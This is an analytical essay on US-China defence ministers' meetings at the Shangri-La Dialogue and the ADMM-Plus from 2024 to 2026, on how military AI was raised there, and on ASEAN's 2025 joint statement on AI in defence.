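Three journalists asked Rear Admiral Hu about the absence later that day, according to IISS's *Cooperative Maritime Security in the Asia-Pacific* (2025), a transcript of the discussion. Hu passed over the first question and answered in his closing remarks. He said that China sends delegations at different levels and that this was "a completely normal work arrangement". He added that he had been entrusted to express China's ideas and that everyone had heard them clearly.

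Hu had a point about the level of China's delegations. Before 2022, a Chinese defence minister had attended only twice, in 2011 and 2019. The ministerial visits in 2022, 2023 and 2024 were the exception, though journalists had come to expect them.

The second absence is harder to attribute to bad relations, because Trump had visited Beijing two weeks earlier and both governments were calling the trip a success. *What to watch at Shangri-La Dialogue after Trump's China visit resets ties* (Wang, 2026), a preview of the conference, reported that Dong's likely absence had already reduced hopes of a high-level sideline meeting. China announced it would send experts and scholars from its military academies. This time Hegseth said he wished his counterpart were there and looked forward to other chances to "cross paths".

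The Tribune (2026) called Meng's team a "bantamweight delegation" with even less heft than Hu's. According to Mothership, Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, thought it was unfair to label the delegation "low-level". Meng is a serving general, and Cui Tiankai, who came with him, is a former vice foreign minister and ambassador to Washington, but neither runs a command or office that an American officer would need to call in a crisis.

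Analysts have offered two main reasons for Dong's absence. William Choong of the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute, a Singapore think tank, said that China had arrived as a major power and did not need its minister to "brave a fusillade of questions" (Walsh and Abbugao, 2026, *China leaders skip Asia defense summit headlined by US*). Jennifer Parker, of the University of Western Australia, called speaking in public "a poisoned chalice" for any Chinese defence minister. Wei and Li both spoke at the dialogue, and Chinese courts have since given both suspended death sentences for corruption.

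Choong's explanation seems the better one. Nobody has linked the sentences to anything Wei or Li said in Singapore. Dong was evidently willing to talk to Hegseth, because the two met at the ADMM-Plus in Kuala Lumpur five months after the 2025 dialogue. In Singapore he would also have had to take questions from foreign academics and journalists. In 2024 the Korea specialist Chung Min Lee asked Dong how anyone could trust China when its words and actions were "totally opposite", and the audience applauded.

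### What the programme has covered

The IISS held its first special session on AI and cyberwarfare in 2018. Shephard, the only media delegate in the room, wrote *US needs to become proactive on AI and cyber threats*. By 2024 the institute was live-streaming its special sessions, which gave them a far larger audience and probably made the speakers more careful.

One of the six special sessions in 2024 was called "AI, cyber defence and future warfare". General Timothy Haugh, then head of US Cyber Command, opened it by describing the American commitment to responsible and secure AI. He contrasted this with countries that want to use AI to control their societies, and praised the American political declaration on military AI, which China had not endorsed. There was no Chinese officer on the panel, and it would have been difficult for one to respond warmly to these remarks.

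The other panellists came from Pakistan, NATO and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Lieutenant General Ahsan Gulrez of Pakistan wanted an international framework covering regulation, transparency and access to AI. Admiral Rob Bauer of NATO pointed out that the war in Ukraine still depended on trenches and artillery as well as drones, and worried that arms control was decaying while new weapons spread.

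Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, made the only proposal with a deadline, asking governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. She also warned that AI was influencing the choice of targets faster and on a larger scale than people can follow.

IISS summarised only the panellists' opening remarks, so a Chinese delegate may have responded later from the floor. On another panel that weekend, Paparo and Cui came closer to an exchange. Paparo listed AI among the new challenges to deterrence. Cui said mutual confidence could produce "sufficient reassurance", which would be a good basis for working together on problems such as AI and climate change.

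Cui wanted the relationship to improve before the two countries cooperated on AI. But an American officer worried about accidents would want that cooperation most while confidence is low.

In his 2024 speech, Dong also named new technology as one of six areas where the region should cooperate on security. His main point about it was that countries should not stretch the idea of national security to block other countries' technological development. This was a complaint about American export controls, similar to one Chinese diplomats had made in Geneva. The questions that the IISS recorded for Dong and Austin were mostly about Taiwan, the South China Sea and alliances, and none was about military AI.

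### 2025: near the subject

The 2025 programme included a plenary session on threats in cyberspace, under the sea and in outer space. Sébastien Lecornu, then France's armed forces minister, thought that no panel would have addressed them so directly three or four years earlier. In *Cyber, Undersea and Outer-Space Defence Challenges* (Lecornu, 2025), he argued that attempts to regulate these areas would mean little unless the major powers took part, and said that China, the United States, Russia and India "must sit at a table".

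No Chinese or American official took up that offer during the session in which the speech was given. Lecornu mentioned AI only in a list of technologies for industry to develop, along with underwater robotics and encryption. In CSIS's *Key Takeaways from the 2025 Shangri-La Dialogue* (2025), two IISS researchers also did not include AI among the weekend's three most prominent themes, which they listed as security across regions, hybrid threats and uncertainty about the international order.

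Hu's panel on maritime security did not discuss AI either, but one exchange is useful for planning talks about uncrewed vessels. Riho Aizawa, a Japanese defence researcher, asked how to keep an accident at sea from growing into a wider conflict. Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, then head of Britain's armed forces, doubted that incidents spiral as easily as people say, but he was open to new safeguards and described how the Cold War safeguards came about. He said governments first need clear communication and political authority to talk, and can then settle how close ships may come to each other and how to manage flying and sonar.

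Hu instead argued that a navy sending ships close to another country's waters creates a risk of friction, even if it means no harm. He supported this with *The Book of Why* by Judea Pearl, an American computer scientist whose work on cause and effect has been important to AI. Hu wanted navies to follow the existing rules strictly, but he said the fundamental solution was not to provoke anyone.

In a discussion of armed drones, Radakin would probably have started with a minimum distance between drones, while Hu would have asked why a foreign drone was there at all. An American delegation would prefer Radakin's approach because it lets American forces stay where they are.

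### 2026: AI everywhere except in Hegseth's speech

AI came up in almost every session in 2026. Mothership's reporters, who watched nearly all of them, noted that Hegseth's address was the exception.

The fullest discussion took place on a panel about threats to strategic stability, a subject that usually means nuclear weapons and missile defence. Bloomberg's *At summit, AI dangers dwarf nuclear concerns* (2026) reported that the conversation kept returning to AI. Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria, who commands Pakistan's rocket force, worried that AI could leave officers too little time to observe a threat, interpret it, decide and act. In that case, he said, "a human can't evaluate the situation fast enough" and people will react irrationally. His concern was partly practical, since Pakistan and India had fought a short war the year before.

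General Onno Eichelsheim, the Dutch chief of defence, agreed that AI could cause escalation but thought it naive to expect armed forces not to use it. Ukraine already used it to anticipate Russian attacks. Spoljaric also returned, two years after calling for a treaty. The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat* reported that no major military power had yet committed to binding restrictions on autonomous weapons.

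Meng, giving the Chinese view, said that the United States and Israel had used AI to select more than a thousand targets in the first days of the Iran war. He said this might make their forces more effective but could also cause the war to get out of control. *Major powers urged to guard strategic stability* (Jiang, 2026) quoted him as warning against a "rules vacuum" and insisting that control over weapons stay "firmly kept in human hands".

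Meng proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers negotiate a treaty not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. On AI, he recalled that China had submitted a position paper under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and said China would support a legally binding agreement "when conditions are ripe". The convention works by consensus, so China would have a large say in when that is. The Next Web adds that the paper does not mention restricting lethal autonomous weapons, and that the Chinese military is investing heavily in AI.

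The reports do not name any American on that panel or describe an American reply. The obvious reply would have been to ask Meng which automatic weapons "human hands" would rule out, which the Shenzhen understanding also left open six months later. The Americans would have learned something even if Meng had declined to answer.

Hegseth and a Chinese delegate did speak publicly that weekend, but on another subject. According to CGTN (2026), the delegate asked how Washington would carry out the presidents' agreement to build a "constructive" relationship of strategic stability. Hegseth called the idea "real, substantive and meaningful" (Capital FM, 2026) and praised both leaders for framing the relationship that way. Either of them could have raised the AI dialogue that China had announced eleven days earlier.

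Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who was in the audience, thought the speech had little substance. In Michigan Public's *Hegseth urges Asian leaders to boost military spending against China* (2026), he said that the path to avoiding conflict between the two countries remained "entirely unclear".

The Next Web reported that the 2026 dialogue produced no agreement or binding commitment on military AI, as one should expect from this conference. The discussion was also one-sided, since the American general who described his country's rules for military AI in 2024 spoke to a panel with no Chinese speaker, and the Chinese general who described his country's rules in 2026 spoke to a panel that apparently had no American.

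### What Singapore wants from the format

*Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing* (Chan, 2026) describes a "Regulation Paradox" in which governments that regulate new technology too early may stifle innovation, while those that wait may find that bad habits have set in. Chan said Singapore had worked with the Netherlands and South Korea on international discussions of military AI because no government wants an AI-enabled weapon that it cannot control.

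Chan argued for smaller coalitions of "the able and willing" to try out ideas, because in fast-moving fields countries could not let the "lowest common denominator" hold them back. This was a polite criticism of consensus by the minister due to take over ASEAN's defence meetings five months later. He did not propose a US–China meeting or a new agreement on AI.

His example was the Guiding Principles for Underwater Infrastructure Defence Exchanges (GUIDE), a legally non-binding text on protecting seabed cables and pipelines that seventeen countries had launched the day before. Singapore had already sponsored a paper on the subject in the ADMM with Brunei and Thailand. It still wanted partners from other regions, and the dialogue was a convenient place to bring them together. So governments can launch an agreed text at the Shangri-La Dialogue, even though the conference adopts none.

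A similar text on military AI would be feasible. Ministers could, for instance, promise to tell one another when an uncrewed vessel had lost contact with its operators. But Chan said that GUIDE's members came from Europe, Southeast Asia, Oceania and the Middle East, which leaves out the United States and China, the two governments that matter most here. A coalition of the willing can move quickly because it does not have to wait for them.

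Singapore also hosts private talks among ministers. MINDEF's *Mr Chan* says that the second of the 2026 roundtables covered misinformation, cyber risks, undersea infrastructure, innovation in emerging technologies and how to get good value from defence spending. In the published summary, at least, new technology appears as something to acquire. This is consistent with DW's *Shangri-La conference* (2026), which described buying more weapons as the main response to worsening security.

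### The case for an informal venue

Ng Eng Hen, Chan's predecessor, gave a good defence of the dialogue in 2024. He thought people should judge a security forum by whether it discusses the real issues, and that expecting the concrete results of a negotiation would set "a very high bar". In his view, the 2024 dialogue met this standard because ministers argued openly about Taiwan and the South China Sea. He remarked that raising such questions in public at the Xiangshan Forum would seem impolite.

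This openness should help with AI. The IISS could schedule a session on the subject in 2018 without asking any government's permission, whereas the ADMM-Plus ministers still left AI out of their joint statement in 2025. Lecornu made a similar point when he thanked the dialogue for its choice of theme. He said that military alliances still concentrated on the threats of the last century and that it was difficult to get newer ones onto their agendas.

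Informal contact can also be more useful than it appears. Ricardo Montero Allende, Chile's defence undersecretary, told Hu's panel in 2025 that a conversation at such a meeting "opens a channel" that might make the difference later. An officer is more likely to believe a strange message about a malfunctioning drone if it comes from someone they have met. The IISS arranged 91 bilateral meetings in 2024 and understood that many more took place without its help.

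Opening the 2026 dialogue, Vietnam's president, To Lam, warned that it should not become a platform for "restating positions" and called for talks that reduce risk. The discussion of military AI fits his description. Haugh and Meng each gave a public account of national policy, which a live-streamed panel encourages. No officer will admit on camera that a targeting system picked the wrong building, though the other side would learn most from such admissions.

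The sponsors are another reason for some caution. The IISS thanked Palantir, Anduril and Google, among others, for supporting the 2024 dialogue, and the German military AI company Helsing helped pay for the 2026 one. There is no evidence that they influenced what anybody said about AI, and the institute gave Spoljaric a prominent place on the programme in both years. Still, a Chinese official who already regards the conference as a Western event would notice that its sponsors sell AI to Western armed forces.

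The most serious weakness is that China can get much of the benefit without sending its minister. In 2026 Chinese representatives spoke in two of the three special sessions and questioned ministers throughout the weekend, while the minister's absence drew some unflattering headlines. The IISS could give China more reason to send its minister by refusing panel seats to junior delegations, but it would then lose speakers like Meng, who are the most willing to discuss military AI in public.

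The IISS might do better to use the off-the-record Sherpa Meeting in January, where one American and one Chinese officer could work through a single case, such as two uncrewed vessels on a collision course with nobody answering the radio. The IISS could put this on the programme without a consensus, but Washington and Beijing would have to send people who know the systems and let them talk.

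## The ADMM-Plus in Kuala Lumpur in 2025 and Cebu in 2026

Hegseth and Dong met on the sidelines of the ADMM-Plus in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, and Hegseth then announced that their armed forces would set up channels for handling incidents. A year later, in Cebu, China sent only the defence attaché from its embassy in Manila, so the two ministers could not meet. Relations between Washington and Beijing were, by most signs, no worse in 2026 than in 2025. But the Philippines had replaced Malaysia as chair, and China had sanctioned the Philippine defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, before he presided over the meeting.

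### One meeting in Kuala Lumpur, two accounts

Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October 2025. Hegseth arrived in Kuala Lumpur the same day after joining Trump in Tokyo, according to CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia*, and met Dong on 31 October. They had spoken by video in September, but this was their first meeting in person.

Hegseth wrote on X that the talks were "good and constructive", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth talks tough in meeting with Chinese counterpart* (2025). He said he had stressed the balance of power in the Indo-Pacific and raised American concerns about China's activities in the South China Sea, around Taiwan and towards US allies.

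Dong's remarks were more general. According to Xinhua, relayed in The Peninsula's *China-US defense talks in Kuala Lumpur aim to strengthen military ties* (2025), he said the Busan summit had laid the foundations for the next phase of relations. He wanted military ties based on equality, mutual respect and peaceful coexistence, and said stronger ties would help prevent misunderstandings and unnecessary escalation.

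Neither man mentioned AI, although China's account of the Busan summit had listed it among possible areas for cooperation. Dong's point about misunderstandings could easily have led to the subject, because an officer who believes a false alert from an AI system misunderstands the other side in the way Dong feared.

That weekend Hegseth wrote that he had spoken to Dong again and that they had agreed to set up military channels to keep problems from escalating, with more meetings to follow. Associated Press' *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels* (2025) attributed the agreement to Hegseth in its headline. The Standard's *US seeks to reboot military channels with China after Trump-Xi meet* (2025) used "reboot", which is probably more accurate because the two armed forces already had a telephone link between their ministries, calls between theatre commanders and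 a maritime consultation agreement from 1998. Hegseth did not explain what the new channels would add.

Beijing's account of the meeting did not mention any agreement on channels, though it came out before Hegseth's announcement and so could not have responded to it. China's later actions are better evidence. Chinese and American officers met in Hawaii from 18 to 20 November under the maritime agreement, and the yearly defence policy talks followed in December. The clearest public commitment from the Chinese side came in September 2026, with the planned memorandum on crisis communication. Neither ministry had reported signing it by early November.

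The Kuala Lumpur meeting therefore seems to have helped existing talks along, but a year later there was no sign of a new channel. If one does open, it could be useful in incidents involving military AI, even though nobody mentioned AI in planning it. For example, an officer could use an ordinary telephone to explain that a drone has lost contact with its operators and is not attacking.

The day after meeting Dong, Hegseth met the Australian, Japanese and Philippine ministers. The *Joint Readout of the Meeting of Defense Ministers* (2025), published by Japan's Ministry of Defense, records the four ministers' serious concern about China's "destabilizing actions" in the East and South China Seas. Dong could have predicted this, because the four countries' ministers had met four times in the previous three years, and he talked to Hegseth anyway. China evidently does not require the United States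 to stay silent about the South China Sea as a condition of meeting.

### Who came to Cebu

The next ADMM-Plus took place in Cebu on 29 October 2026. Two days before, China's defence ministry announced that its defence attaché in the Philippines, the embassy officer who deals with the Philippine armed forces, would attend (Interaksyon's *China to send defense attaché to ASEAN meeting in Philippines* (2026)). Global Times' *ADMM‑Plus convenes with China topics being exploited* (2026) called this China's lowest-level representation since the forum began in 2010. The attaché, Senior Captain Yang Lei, could state China's position and report back, but he had no authority to settle anything with Hegseth.

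In Cebu on 28 October, Hegseth met ASEAN's ministers as a group, proposed a US–ASEAN framework for defence cooperation, and held talks with several other ministers. According to *India reviews defence ties with Quad partners at ADMM-Plus* (Rana, 2026), one of them was India's Rajnath Singh, who also met his Japanese and Australian counterparts that day.

It is less clear whether Hegseth attended the ADMM-Plus itself on Thursday. Global Times' *How the Philippines put up barriers to China's participation in ADMM-Plus* (2026) reported that he skipped it. *Hegseth reassures Southeast Asia of US commitment, pledges stronger defence ties* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne on Wednesday, had said he would join. *Gibo pushes rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus* (Angeles, 2026), whose title uses Teodoro's nickname, described Thursday's opening and placed Hegseth at Wednesday's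 meeting, but did not say who represented the United States on Thursday. His absence is plausible, but these reports do not confirm it, and Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with a reason to make the meeting look badly attended.

Global Times also reported that nine countries sent no defence minister, including China, the United States, Russia, Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia. Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military commentator, told the newspaper that the absences were a silent protest against the way Manila had used its chairmanship. That is hard to believe of Hegseth at least, because the United States is the Philippines' treaty ally and he was due to spend part of Wednesday with the Philippine, Japanese and Australian defence chiefs.

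AI might not have come up even if both ministers had been present. Angeles reported that Teodoro, in his opening remarks, asked the ministers to respect international law, keep up the forum's practical cooperation, and do more about food and energy security. He also mentioned undersea infrastructure and the safety of seafarers caught in foreign wars. He did not list military AI as a priority, although ASEAN's defence ministers had adopted a statement on it the year before.

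### The argument over the invitation

By October relations between the Philippines and China were badly strained. China had imposed sanctions on Teodoro in June. On 20 July a small Chinese coastguard boat entered the lagoon at Second Thomas Shoal and came "provocatively close" to the grounded ship that the Philippines keeps there as an outpost, according to CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia*. China Daily's *A late invitation, a regional cost* (2026) printed a photograph from that day at the shoal, with a caption accusing Philippine sailors of harassing the Chinese crew. In September, Teodoro publicly rebuked a Chinese note in Seoul. *Teodoro's public rebuke of Chinese note in Seoul risks adding tension* (Loo and Cepeda, 2026) said this could make relations worse.

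China Daily set out a timeline of the invitation. On 14 October the Philippine public broadcaster reported that Teodoro thought it would be difficult to invite China under the circumstances, though he suggested China might take part in some other way. On 23 October he said that Manila had sent China notice on the 22nd, seven days before the meeting. The newspaper objected to both the date and the word "notice", because it considered a notice less courteous than an invitation. Manila says the notice came with an invitation to join.

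Beijing made its formal complaint on the day of the meeting. Zhang Xiaogang, the defence ministry's spokesperson, said a "self-serving politician" had abused the Philippine chairmanship to obstruct China. Xinhua's *China accuses Philippines of allowing certain politician to obstruct China's participation* (2026) quoted Zhang as saying this violated ASEAN's principle of consensus and undermined "China's legitimate rights as a member of the mechanism". Global Times added that the Philippines had treated China differently from other countries in registration and protocol, but gave no details.

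Teodoro answered at a press conference that afternoon. Angeles (2026), in *Gibo rejects China's claims of unfair treatment at ASEAN defense talks*, quoted him as saying that the complaint was China's position and that ASEAN's members "would have let me know" if they agreed with it. He said that Yang had been able to speak and that Yang's views were no different from what Chinese ministries usually say. He added that China and the other seven partners attend subject to ASEAN's rules, and that "ASEAN proper" decides how to hear them.

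The two governments disagree about what kind of body the ADMM-Plus is. Zhang called China a member with rights, while Teodoro considers it a dialogue partner, which is closer to a guest. China Daily's argument had a reasonable basis in the forum's founding rules, which call for arrangements that make it easier for the partners to attend. Teodoro was right that ASEAN runs the forum, but this does not show that ASEAN as a whole chose to write to China a week beforehand. The chair's defence ministry sends the letters and can do a good deal through timing and protocol without asking anyone for a formal decision.

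The evidence on what other ASEAN governments thought is poor. Zhang claimed that they had questioned and opposed Manila's conduct, and an unnamed source told Global Times that many had done so in preparatory meetings. The newspaper conceded that it could not verify whether any of them had complained to Teodoro. Teodoro said that nobody had, but this is not strong evidence either, because ASEAN governments seldom criticise the chair openly and some may have preferred to stay out of the quarrel.

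The Chinese complaint about the date is justified if China Daily reported Teodoro's own remarks correctly, because a week is very little time to arrange a defence minister's visit. The complaint about protocol is weaker. Teodoro greeted the visiting ministers himself, while an undersecretary, Ignacio Madriaga, greeted Yang. Ray Powell, a former American defence attaché, called this "perfectly honorable" and said China should have sent its minister if it wanted Teodoro to greet its representative (Angeles, 2026, in *Expert backs Gibo’s snub of Chinese defense attaché in Cebu*).

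Dong might not have gone to Cebu even if the invitation had been sent earlier. AsiaOne's *Philippines-China tensions resurface at the close of ASEAN defence gathering* (2026), another Reuters report, said that he was likely at an important Communist Party meeting in Beijing that week. If so, he would have been absent anyway, and the late invitation gave Beijing a grievance to cite as the reason.

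China Daily also blamed Manila for the loss of "a possible China-US defense ministerial meeting", which neither government had announced. *China's absence at PH-hosted defense meet seen as missed chance* (Guay, 2026) reported the opposite view from the Philippine side, that China had wasted an opportunity to deal directly with its neighbours. Both views assume that Dong was free to travel.

### The declaration that failed in 2015

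Kuala Lumpur had also hosted the ADMM-Plus in November 2015, and that meeting is still the best-known failure in the forum's history. A week earlier, the American destroyer *Lassen* had sailed close to an artificial island that China had built in the South China Sea. The ministers did not sign the joint declaration planned for 4 November. The United States and some others wanted it to mention the South China Sea, and China did not. American officials said China had lobbied ASEAN members to leave the subject out, while China's defence ministry blamed countries from outside the region for trying to force it in.

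Malaysia cancelled the signing and instead issued a chairman's statement, which required no signatures. Its defence minister, Hishammuddin Hussein, said a declaration would not have resolved the competing claims.

Most of the declaration's contents played no part in its failure. A sentence on military AI in the draft would have been lost too, even if all eighteen governments then taking part had agreed to it in full. A chair who wanted the ministers to adopt something on AI would do better to put it in a separate text. The ministers adopted a separate short joint statement on practical confidence-building measures in 2018, when US–China relations were poor.

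The declaration was never signed, but Ash Carter, then the US defence secretary, met his Chinese counterpart, Chang Wanquan, the day before the signing was due, and they argued about the *Lassen*. A sideline meeting needs the consent of only two governments, so it can go ahead while the larger forum is deadlocked.

### Contact and refusal since 2010

The table gives selected meetings. The ministers also met in Bangkok in 2019, and in 2020 and 2021 the forum took place by video.

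| Year and host | US–China relations | Host's relations with Beijing | US and Chinese ministers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, Vietnam | China had suspended military exchanges in January | Strained over the South China Sea | Met |
| 2015, Malaysia | Tense after the *Lassen*'s voyage | Good | Met |
| 2018, Singapore | Planned ministers' talks in Beijing had fallen through | Fairly good | Met |
| 2022, Cambodia | Several military channels closed since August | Very close | Met |
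| 2023, Indonesia | Presidents agreed to restore channels hours earlier | Good | No meeting, as China had no defence minister |
| 2024, Laos | Most channels open | Very close | China refused |
| 2025, Malaysia | Presidents had met the day before | Good | Met |
| 2026, Philippines | Presidents had met five weeks earlier | Hostile | No meeting, as China sent its attaché |

The first ADMM-Plus, in Hanoi in October 2010, was one of the most useful for the United States and China. China had suspended military exchanges that January over American arms sales to Taiwan, and in June it had turned down a visit by Robert Gates, the American defence secretary. In Hanoi, General Liang Guanglie invited Gates to Beijing, and he went three months later.

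Something similar happened in 2018. The United States had imposed sanctions on a Chinese military procurement department and its director, Li Shangfu, and plans for the ministers to meet in Beijing collapsed. James Mattis and Wei Fenghe instead met at the ADMM-Plus in Singapore in October, and Wei went to Washington for talks three weeks later.

When Austin and Wei met in Siem Reap, Cambodia, on 22 November 2022, the channels that China had closed that August were still shut. They talked for about an hour and a half, mainly about Taiwan and unsafe encounters between aircraft. The forum allowed the two ministers to meet when their officials could not arrange routine meetings. But the channels stayed closed for another year, and China declined the call about the balloon ten weeks after the meeting.

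At the ADMM-Plus in Jakarta in November 2023, Austin had no Chinese counterpart to meet because the post of defence minister was vacant. Xi had removed Li Shangfu in October and did not appoint Dong until the end of December. Biden and Xi had just agreed at Woodside to restore military contact, and Austin was in Jakarta within hours of their meeting.

Dong's refusal to meet Austin in Vientiane, the capital of Laos, is the most discouraging case for anyone hoping the two countries will discuss military AI at the ADMM-Plus. Austin disclosed the refusal on 20 November 2024, while both men were in the city, four days after Biden and Xi reached their understanding in Lima on AI and nuclear weapons. China's defence ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. No other ADMM-Plus has come so soon after an agreement between the presidents on military AI, and the ministers could at least have named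 the officials who would work out what the agreement meant.

### What decides whether the ministers meet

The state of relations between the two governments does not explain very well when their ministers meet. They met in 2010, 2018 and 2022, when China had suspended exchanges, closed channels or let planned talks fall through. China refused to meet in 2024, when most of the channels were open.

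The timing of presidential summits is a better guide. The Hanoi meeting came three months before Hu Jintao's state visit to Washington, and the one in Singapore came six weeks before Trump and Xi had dinner in Buenos Aires. Austin and Wei met eight days after Biden and Xi had talked in Bali, and Hegseth and Dong met the day after Trump and Xi met in Busan. When defence ministers meet in the run-up to a summit or just after one, they are carrying out a policy their presidents have already chosen.

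But a summit is clearly not enough to bring about a meeting between the two defence ministers. The Lima summit did not lead to one in Vientiane, perhaps because Austin had only two months left in office and China had little to lose by refusing to meet him. The Cebu meeting took place between Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 and Trump's to Shenzhen in November. The thaw was only partial. AsiaOne's *Hegseth likely to face questions on US role in Indo-Pacific* (2026) described tension with China as rising when Hegseth arrived, and in Cebu he and Japan's defence minister agreed to work on a stronger defence of the chain of islands off China's coast. Still, Hegseth had accompanied Trump to Beijing in May, and the state of relations between the two capitals seems unlikely to explain why China sent an attaché.

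The chair's relations with Beijing help to explain that decision. They affect whether China's minister attends, but good relations do not guarantee that he will meet his American counterpart. Laos is about as friendly to China as any ASEAN member, yet Dong came to Vientiane and refused to meet Austin. A dispute with the chair does not always keep the minister away either. Vietnam was in dispute with China over the South China Sea in 2010, but Liang still went to Hanoi and met Gates.

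So the evidence that the chair matters comes largely from Cebu, where the Party meeting could also explain Dong's absence. He had also missed the Shangri-La Dialogue that May, when the Philippines had no say over the invitations. The rank of his replacement is stronger evidence. The Party meeting may explain why Dong stayed in Beijing, but it does not explain why China sent an embassy officer in his place. In 2023, when China had no defence minister, it still sent someone more senior to Jakarta. Ding Duo, of China's National Institute for South China Sea Studies, told Global Times that the downgrade reflected the state of China's ties with the Philippines. He is probably right, although a Chinese analyst has an incentive to blame Manila.

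The ministers can meet only if China's minister attends and Beijing wants to talk. A hostile chair makes attendance less likely, and a new dispute over Taiwan can lead Beijing to refuse a meeting on the day. Collin Koh, a security scholar in Singapore, called Manila's position as a chair in dispute with China "particularly sensitive" (AsiaOne). It would have been even more sensitive if a Chinese and a Philippine drone had collided near Second Thomas Shoal that month. The ADMM-Plus would have been an obvious place to discuss the accident, but the Philippines, as chair, would have been a party to it.

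The ADMM-Plus has a better record than the Shangri-La Dialogue of bringing US and Chinese defence ministers together when direct channels are closed. China agreed to a meeting in Siem Reap in November 2022 but refused one in Singapore seven months later, with much the same channels closed both times. The Bali summit partly explains the difference. The format may also have helped, because a Chinese minister faces no public questioning at the ADMM-Plus and can present his attendance as support for ASEAN.

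The direct channels kept working in 2026. Four days after the Cebu meeting, American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington for their crisis communications talks, which did not require an invitation from the Philippines.

### Working-level contact in 2026

Despite China's quarrel with the chair, Chinese officers took part in the forum's practical work that year. In September all nineteen ADMM-Plus countries joined Trident Resolve, an exercise in Indonesia on disaster relief, medical response and cyber security. The China Daily article that condemned Teodoro also praised the exercise as an example of how the forum should work.

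The Philippines and Japan, co-chairs of the maritime security group, ran a joint activity in September. Teodoro described it as practical defence cooperation held in Subic, a Philippine port. China Daily described it as an exercise in disputed waters near Scarborough Shoal, which China calls Huangyan Island, and said that only two other ASEAN countries sent ships. Both descriptions may be accurate, since Subic is on the coast facing the shoal.

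This is a problem for talks on uncrewed vessels, which would fit best in this group. Chinese officers are unlikely to explain what their drones do when they lose contact with an operator to the Philippines and Japan, the group's co-chairs until 2027. They might be more willing to discuss a runaway AI agent during a cyber exercise like the one in Indonesia, where they worked alongside the Americans.

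## The ASEAN defence ministers' 2025 statement on military AI

ASEAN's defence ministers asked the Experts' Working Groups to take up AI well before those exercises, in a joint statement on AI in defence issued in Penang, Malaysia, on 26 February 2025. In it, the ministers identify the main dangers of military AI quite well, set no limits on its use, and promise a good deal of training. The United States and China did not sign the statement, and by the end of October 2026 there was little public evidence that the working groups had acted on the request.

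### Four dangers

The ministers were in Penang for a retreat, an informal meeting they hold in addition to their main annual one. Their statement is three pages long, with thirteen opening paragraphs and four commitments (ASEAN, 2025). All ten governments then in ASEAN adopted it; Timor-Leste joined that October.

The ministers wrote that AI could make armed forces more precise and accurate. They then listed four risks without explaining them: an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence and a lower threshold for conflict.

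An arms race can start when each government buys AI weapons because it expects its neighbours to. The ministers had their own countries in mind as well as the great powers, since they noted that ASEAN's defence establishments were already putting AI to military use.

Miscalculation means acting on a mistaken belief about what the other side is doing. For example, surveillance software might label trawlers sheltering from a storm as a maritime militia, leading a navy to send warships to stop a landing that nobody had planned.

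People become overdependent on a system when they have relied on it for so long that they stop checking it. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members, because its software misidentified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The operators had about a minute to decide, and they believed what the screen showed. That software was much simpler than today's AI, which people are tempted to check less because it is right more often.

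The fourth risk is that a government may be more willing to start a fight if it would lose only machines. Losing only machines can also make a government less likely to retaliate. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said it would have made a big difference had anyone been aboard, and he called off a planned strike that night. But a government that expects its rival to tolerate the loss of a drone may also be more willing to shoot one down.

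The ministers did not mention AI in nuclear command. They mentioned disarmament and non-proliferation only to say that AI's effects on them need more assessment.

### Human judgement and accountability

In the tenth paragraph, the ministers recognised a need for safeguards, including "measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". This wording is loose enough to cover a training course for officers, which would not ensure that an officer decides anything. The phrase is in the opening part of the text, where the ministers give their reasons for acting, and they did not repeat it in the commitments.

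The first commitment is firmer. The ministers promised to promote accountable and responsible use of AI and to ensure that accountability "can never be transferred to machines". This makes a human answerable for an attack but doesn't require a human to decide to make it. If a warship's automatic gun picked out a target, fired and hit an airliner, an officer would have to answer for the deaths under the Penang principle, but nobody would have needed to approve the shot. The rule that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting was vague, but it called for human involvement in the decision.

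The principle is still worth having. Officers who know they will answer for a system's mistakes have a reason to test it properly. If a system sinks a fishing boat, a government that accepts the principle cannot blame a software fault and claim that nobody is responsible.

The ministers tied their safeguards to "their respective obligations" under international law, which differ from country to country. Vietnam and the Philippines, but not Indonesia or Singapore, belong to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires governments to review new weapons for legality.

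### What the ministers left out

The statement defines none of its terms, including "AI" and "control", and in one place it uses "military domain/defence sector" without indicating whether the two differ.

This has already caused some confusion. At a meeting of defence scholars six months later, a researcher from the Brunei defence ministry's institute credited the ministers with stressing transparency and "human-in-the-loop" oversight, but neither term is in the statement. A human in the loop usually means a person who must approve each action, which is a much stricter requirement than a measure that relates to judgement. If a specialist inside an ASEAN defence ministry can read the statement as stricter than it is, a Chinese or American official could just as easily read it as weaker.

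The ministers prohibited nothing and did not mention autonomous weapons. They did not ask governments to tell one another which systems they were buying or when a system had failed. They set no deadlines or review date and assigned nobody to check progress.

The need for consensus partly explains why the statement is not more specific, but the ministers can agree on more detail. In October 2025 they adopted a concept paper on protecting undersea cables and pipelines that contains guiding principles for cooperation. Cables are an easier subject, though, because every country wants its own to be safe and none has to discuss its weapons.

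The United States and China could not sign the statement in Penang because the ADMM admits only ASEAN members. But the ministers cited the UN resolution on military AI that both countries had supported two months earlier, so neither could easily object to the statement's general direction.

### The commitment that reaches Washington and Beijing

The ministers' second commitment was to improve the technology of ASEAN's armed forces and narrow the gaps between them. They planned to do this through training, joint research, sharing experience and technology transfers on agreed terms.

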